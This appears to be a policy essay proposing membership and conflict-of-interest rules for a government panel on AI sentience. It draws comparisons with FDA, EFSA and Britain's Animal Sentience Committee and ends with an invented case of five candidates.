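It will also be hard to tell whether the four company employees affect the UN panel's conclusions. The panel issues a joint report and acknowledges that no member endorses every point in it, so nobody can remove the employees' views and see whether the conclusions change. Comparing its conclusions with the EU panel's would not help much, because the two panels have different tasks and Bengio sits on both.

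## Membership and declaration rules for a panel on AI sentience

No government appears to have set up an advisory panel to judge whether AI systems are sentient. The EU and UN panels on AI deal mainly with AI's effects on people, and Britain's Animal Sentience Committee deals only with animals. A government that wants such a panel can therefore settle the conflict-of-interest rules before it appoints members, who might oppose rules that would disqualify them.

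*The Sentience Readiness Index* (Rost, 2026) scored 31 jurisdictions on how ready they were for the possibility of sentient AI. Britain came first with 49 points out of 100, helped by its law on animal sentience, and none rated better than "Partially Prepared". The scores are rough because language models helped produce them.

### Who assesses AI systems now, and who pays

Developers, nonprofits and universities currently do this work. They mostly study consciousness, the capacity for any subjective experience. Sentience also requires the capacity for experiences that feel good or bad, so a system might be conscious without being sentient.

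In *Initial results of the Digital Consciousness Model*, Shiller, Duffy and colleagues (2026) combined 13 views of what consciousness is with 206 properties that might indicate it. They found that the evidence was against 2024 language models being conscious, but not decisively. Most of the team works at Rethink Priorities, a nonprofit research group.

Anthropic studies its own models. Its constitution for its model Claude, quoted in *A warning about 'model welfare'* (Suleyman, 2026), describes the company as "not sure" whether Claude's interests matter for their own sake. Anthropic has started to act on this uncertainty, and in October 2026 it announced a ban on "sustained and needless" cruelty toward Claude (Elgan, *Is AI conscious?*, 2026). Such precautions may be sensible, but Anthropic both decides on them and sells Claude.

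The same problem affects research. In *Welfare Regard in Multi-Agent Systems*, Cassel, Azarbal and Soligo (2026) measured how considerately five AI models treated one another, without trying to settle whether any of them could suffer. The researchers, who worked in an Anthropic program, found that an Anthropic model was the most considerate overall. They published their code, but readers will trust the result more if someone without ties to the company reproduces it.

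Some of the money comes from foundations. Longview Philanthropy, for example, supports the University of Toronto's *Artificial Consciousness Initiative*, a three-year project due to start in fall 2026.

Independent safety testing is further along than sentience testing, but nobody has solved its funding problem either. Anthropic is paying the consulting firm Accenture to put evaluators inside Anthropic. According to Stanciuc's *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* (2026), Anthropic conceded in *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) that there was no settled way to fund such work, and it thought pooled or government money would be better. A month later, in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), Anthropic wrote that evaluators shouldn't own shares in the company they assess or depend on it financially. A paid evaluator can meet that standard only if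 it can afford to lose the contract, which is easier for Accenture than for a small nonprofit.

### Britain's Animal Sentience Committee

The British Parliament created the Animal Sentience Committee in a 2022 law to report on whether ministers have properly considered the welfare of sentient animals. The law already defines which animals count as sentient, so the committee leaves aside the definition and philosophical meaning of sentience. A panel on AI would have to start with those questions. The committee's membership rules are still the nearest existing model for such a panel.

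The environment secretary chooses the members through an open competition, without input from the panel, for four-year terms that are usually renewable once. The environment department (Defra) advertised for seven members in *Recruitment Round for the Animal Welfare Committee and Animal Sentience Committee* (2022). The panel began full work in May 2023 with five members and a chair, Michael Seals, who described its start in *The role of the Animal Sentience Committee* (2024).

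The Animal Sentience Committee's *Terms of Reference* (2023) requires members to declare jobs, consulting work, grants and shares connected with farming, as well as ties to animal protection societies, research bodies and the veterinary profession. At each meeting, members with a direct commercial interest in the subject decide, after consulting the chair, whether to leave the discussion. Members may not examine a policy if they advised the government on it through another expert panel.

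Few ties seem to disqualify anyone from the Animal Sentience Committee. Its *Register of members' interests* (2024) has no minimum value for declarations, and the chair lists a farm and shares in the supermarket chain Tesco. Penny Hawkins heads a department at the RSPCA, an animal welfare charity. Christine Nicol lists research money from egg producers and the RSPCA, all of which went to her universities. Another member declares a friend with an interest in a cattle tuberculosis test. Readers can see that these ties could bias members in different directions, which is reassuring. But members have a large say in whether they step aside, which would be a weak safeguard on a panel with billions of dollars at stake.

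### What researchers have proposed

Jonathan Birch, a philosopher at the London School of Economics, wants governments to set up sentience committees. According to Rost, Birch argues that a society should take precautions for any being that credible science suggests might be sentient, without waiting for proof.

Birch's funding shows how hard it may be to find members without ties. He sits on the Animals in Science Committee, a British panel on animal experiments, and its register lists his current or recent research funding from Google Research and Microsoft Research, among others. Both companies develop AI. Such grants are common among leading academics, and the register gives no amounts. Still, if the panel on AI sentience barred everyone with a grant from an AI developer, it might have to exclude Birch, who was one of the people who proposed it.

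Butlin and Lappas (2025), in *Principles for Responsible AI Consciousness Research*, wrote five principles for organizations that study AI consciousness or build advanced AI. They ask organizations to:

- study the subject mainly to prevent suffering and to understand the risks and benefits of conscious AI;
- build conscious systems only if this serves that purpose and they take effective steps to limit suffering;
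- move forward gradually and consult outside experts;
- share what they learn, except with people who might misuse it;
- avoid overconfident claims about AI consciousness.

These principles are voluntary and don't cover who should sit on a public panel. Butlin and Lappas also want independent experts to audit companies' consciousness assessments. They suggest that an auditor could work for several competing companies, presumably to avoid depending on any one of them. That would help against pressure from a single client, but not if all the clients wanted the auditor to find that their systems feel nothing.

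Butlin and Lappas disclosed a tie to Conscium, a company that sells software for testing AI agents and hosts debates such as *Can We Make AIs Sentient*. Conscium funded Butlin's work on the paper, and Lappas is affiliated with the company. Such a company could gain if consciousness audits became common.

### Why sentience is harder to judge than a drug

When a panel misjudges a drug, later evidence often exposes the mistake, as a long trial did with Vioxx. Scientists have no agreed test for checking a panel's answer about sentience, so a bad conflict rule could distort the advice for decades without anyone being able to prove it. The panel also couldn't earn trust by being proved right, so it would depend more than a drug panel on rules that people consider fair.

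Theories of consciousness differ even on what counts as evidence. Shiller and colleagues point out that being made of biological neurons is strong evidence on some theories and largely irrelevant on others. Computational functionalists think the right computations are enough for consciousness, whatever machine runs them. The neuroscientist Anil Seth and others argue that only living things can be conscious. Rost describes two analyses that applied the same theory to current AI systems and reached opposite conclusions.

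An official who knows the candidates' theories can therefore strongly influence the panel's answer by choosing its members. Suppose a chatbot has a 40% chance of being sentient if functionalism is right, and no chance if only living things can be conscious. A panel that is 75% confident in functionalism will put the overall chance at 30%, while one that is 25% confident will put it at 10%, even if they agree on every fact about the chatbot.

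Many of the best-qualified people have also taken public positions on AI sentience. Suleyman, who co-founded the AI company DeepMind and went on to run Microsoft's AI division, wrote in September 2026 that AIs "do not feel, experience, or suffer". Hoel and Aguirre (2026) argued in *The Rights Monster* that the architecture of current neural networks makes them unlikely to be conscious. Berg (2025), by contrast, argued in *The Evidence for AI Consciousness, Today* that dismissing the possibility was no longer tenable.

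### How a developer could lose or gain

A finding that a chatbot is sentient could be very expensive for its developer. Butlin and Lappas think a company that accidentally builds a conscious system should generally pause its work and not release the system. They also think large-scale use of such systems is very unlikely to be justified. If regulators agreed, the developer could lose its main product. Milder rules, such as limits on how many copies the developer may run or what experiments it may do on them, would also cost money. Butlin and Lappas warn that a company may have a "strong commercial incentive to ignore indications of consciousness".

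But a finding of sentience could also help to sell a companion chatbot. Butlin and Lappas expect that people who believe a chatbot is conscious may use it more for company, feel closer to it and trust it more. A customer who thinks her chatbot would miss her is probably less likely to cancel her subscription. The promise of a conscious machine could attract investors too. If the finding were no sentience, a company could instead advertise its product as a tool people can use without guilt.

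A panel member's financial tie to an AI developer doesn't show which answer on sentience would be profitable. A drug company almost always wants a yes vote on its own drug, so researchers could test whether FDA panel members with ties to the sponsor favored it. On sentience, one developer may want a yes and another a no, and a company that sells both office software and AI companions may want a different answer for each. Researchers would struggle to detect bias afterward, so it makes sense to exclude people with financial ties from the start, whichever answer those ties seem to favor.

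### Jobs, shares and cooling-off periods

Nobody appears to have drafted membership rules for a panel on AI sentience. The judgments here about how well each kind of rule would fit are therefore mostly inferences from the record at the FDA, the EPA and EFSA, though a few points come directly from researchers, companies or politicians.

A panel on AI sentience would need to bar developers' current employees, because recusal would not be enough. A finding about one company's chatbot would affect every company that builds similar ones, so a developer's employee would have to miss nearly every discussion. The EU's AI panel shows that such a ban is workable.

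The same problem arose in Britain when Matt Clifford, chair of the public research funding agency ARIA, took a senior role at Anthropic and intended to keep both positions. In *AI safety and ARIA governance* (2026), a House of Commons letter to the minister for AI, the MP Chi Onwurah asked whether any conflict would be too significant to manage through recusal. On a sentience panel, a member's job at an AI developer would be too significant to manage that way.

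A sentience panel should bar anyone who owns shares in an AI developer, as EFSA does with food companies and as Anthropic wants for its own evaluators. The ban should include unvested shares, which an employee receives only after staying for a set time, and options, which are rights to buy shares later at a fixed price. Anthropic has filed for a public offering (Nolan, *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction*, 2026), so more researchers may soon hold shares they can easily sell.

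Options need particular care because their value can swing much more than the share price. Suppose a scientist has options to buy 10,000 shares at $50 each, and the shares trade at $60. If she used the options today, she would make $100,000. If the panel's finding pushed the price down by 10%, to $54, she would make $40,000. A colleague with $100,000 in ordinary shares would lose $10,000. A rule based on the current value of a holding would treat the two of them alike. However, the panel should exempt funds that own shares in many companies, as EFSA does, because most pension savers have some money in large technology companies.

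EFSA's two-year wait for former industry employees would suit a sentience panel fairly well. Knowledge of the newest models goes out of date quickly, but a recent employee can share it as a witness. Knowledge of theories of consciousness stays current much longer, so it would still be useful after the wait. If a former employee still holds stock options, the two years should start when she gives them up. The wait would not address bias that comes from a member's opinions.

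### Research money and waivers

EFSA's 25% limit on company research funding is too high for a panel whose members may vote on their own funder's main product. A sentience panel should set a lower limit on combined funding from all developers and require members to recuse themselves whenever a funder's system is under review. Recusal is a reasonable requirement because a grant is a weaker tie than a salary, and a total ban might exclude some of the best candidates.

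Members should also declare money from donors who have financed developers, since Ahmed reported close ties of that kind at the UN's AI panel.

A sentience panel should publish every waiver, and the reasons for it, before the meeting. This should include authorizations for appearance issues, which the FDA keeps secret. The panel should also follow EFSA in refusing waivers to voting members, and grant them only to people who help with technical drafting.

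Members of the Animal Sentience Committee can declare a tie to officials in confidence, and keep it off the public register, if a contract forbids them to reveal it. An AI panel shouldn't copy this exception. AI developers often make researchers sign confidentiality agreements, so it could hide the ties that matter most. A candidate who can't get permission to publish a tie should give evidence to the panel instead of joining it.

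### Stated views and balance across theories

Deborah Rice's case at the EPA showed why a panel needs a clear rule on stated views. If a panel on AI sentience excluded people for views they had stated, most of those left would be people who hadn't thought much about the question. Members should instead be allowed to serve after declaring their publications, testimony and any statements they have signed.

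The form could also ask each member how likely the system is to be sentient, and what would change that estimate. Specialists already make similar estimates. In a survey that Rost cites, 67 of them gave a median chance of 20% that someone would create a digital mind by 2030. The panel could publish its members' estimates from before and after they heard the evidence. If nobody's estimate changed, readers would know that the choice of members had probably determined the result.

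A stated view should exclude someone only if no evidence could change it. The Institute of Medicine committee recommended roughly the same limit for the FDA. Applying this rule takes care, because a scientist who thinks that only living things can be conscious may fairly say that no test of a chatbot would change her mind. She should still be able to name a discovery about brains that would.

Balance matters more on this panel than on a drug panel, because the answer can depend on which theories the members hold. The mix of specialties that a judge accepted for the EPA's clean air panel would do little to balance this one, since a neuroscientist, a philosopher and an engineer can all be functionalists. The rules should require the appointing official to balance the members by theory, with no family of theories in the majority and some seats for people who haven't committed to a theory.

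Quotas of this kind require someone to draw up the list of theories, and equal seats would give a fringe theory as much weight as a leading one. Shiller and colleagues dealt with a similar problem by asking experts how plausible each view was. They also reported the result for each view separately, so that readers who disagreed with the ratings could ignore them. They approached about 30 experts for this small pilot survey, and a government would need a much larger one.

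A panel could use that method instead of a single yes-or-no vote. For each main theory, it would report how likely the system is to be sentient if that theory is right. Members could argue about specific questions, such as whether a chatbot's parts share information in the way a theory requires. An official who packed the panel with functionalists would gain much less, because readers could still see what the other theories implied.

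### Later payments and removal

Drug companies paid many FDA advisers after their votes, and AI developers could just as easily hire a philosopher after her panel had reported. Members should have to declare any job, fee, grant or shares they receive from a developer for two years after they leave, and the government should publish the declarations. Members would then know that the public would hear about any later job. The contract members sign when they join should include this duty, since a government has little power over people who have already left.

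Members also need protection from mass dismissals like those at the EPA. The British rules offer little, because the environment secretary can end a member's appointment for performance or conduct he or she considers unsatisfactory. That standard is too vague for a panel that could anger a major industry, or a government that has promised voters an AI boom. Fixed, staggered terms and removal only for cause would suit this panel, as they would the EPA's.

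The rules of Britain's Animal Sentience Committee protect its reports well. The committee chooses its own subjects, nobody outside it can review or approve its reports, and ministers must reply to Parliament within three months. An AI panel should have all three protections. Members of the committee can have their differences noted, but the chair decides the final text. On a question as uncertain as AI sentience, panel members who disagree should also be able to publish their own opinions.

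### Five candidates for one panel

In an invented case, a government asks a panel whether a chatbot made by a company called Tarn is sentient. Five people apply:

- Okafor is an engineer at Tarn, with shares that vest next year.
- Lindgren, a neuroscientist, left Tarn 14 months ago and has sold all her shares.
- Marchetti is a professor at a public university. Tarn provides 20% of the money for her research on machine consciousness, through a grant to the university for testing this chatbot.
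- Rahman, a professor with no financial ties to any developer, has written a book arguing that no computer can be conscious.
- Sutter works for a charity that campaigns for AI rights.

The last column applies the rules suggested above.

| Candidate | FDA-style rules | EFSA-style rules | Suggested rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Okafor | Gives evidence only, unless he gets a waiver | Gives evidence only | Gives evidence only |
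| Lindgren | Sits and votes | Gives evidence only, for another ten months | Gives evidence only, for another ten months |
| Marchetti | Sits and votes only with a waiver | Sits and votes | Sits, but steps aside for Tarn's chatbot |
| Rahman | Sits and votes | Sits and votes | Sits and votes, with her views on the public form |
| Sutter | Sits and votes | Gives evidence only | Gives evidence only |

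Under FDA-style rules, Lindgren can vote because she no longer has a stake in Tarn, although the agency might privately consider whether her old job makes her appear biased. If she had kept her shares, she would need a waiver. Marchetti needs one because American law treats her university's interest in the grant as her own. Sutter doesn't, as long as her charity has no financial stake in the answer.

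EFSA-style rules almost reverse these results. They make Lindgren wait two years and exclude campaigners with a stake in the outcome, but they allow Marchetti, whose funding from Tarn is under the 25% limit. Of the five, only Marchetti and Rahman remain. Rahman has already published her answer to the panel's question in a book, which she might not even have to declare on EFSA's form.

The wording of the question could matter as much as the members' ties. If the government asked whether chatbots in general can be sentient, an FDA-style agency might decide that the criminal conflict law didn't apply, as the FDA seems to have done at its 2005 painkiller meeting. Okafor might then vote without a waiver. The rules for a sentience panel should cover general questions too.

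### Would enough people be left?

Under the suggested rules, only Rahman could vote on Tarn's chatbot, which seems to show that strict rules would leave the panel empty. This objection has some merit, because EFSA's rules seem to exclude many experts in fields that rely heavily on industry money. Shiller and colleagues note that outside researchers can't closely inspect the newest models, so excluding people with ties could also exclude those who know the systems best.

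But a real panel would attract far more than five applicants, and it wouldn't need many members. The Animal Sentience Committee has six. Many relevant experts have also never worked on AI. When Shiller and colleagues wanted ratings of the different views of consciousness, they asked philosophers of mind and cognitive scientists, not necessarily people who study digital minds. Scientists who study anesthesia, brain injuries or animal minds know a lot about consciousness and probably need a developer's money less.

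Witnesses can supply much of the technical knowledge. Okafor could explain how Tarn trained the chatbot and answer the panel's questions without voting on the result. The panel would also need the power to demand documents, since a company's witnesses may leave out whatever hurts its case.

The objection would be much stronger against a rule that also excluded people for their stated views, because that could remove most of those who have studied the question. Even without such a rule, the hardest seats to fill will be those for experts on the inner workings of large models, since many of them work for developers or recently did. If those seats stay empty, the government should first shorten the two-year wait for former employees, and only then consider relaxing the ban on shares. A former employee who has sold all her shares may still feel loyal to the company, but she no longer loses money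 if the panel's findings hurt it.
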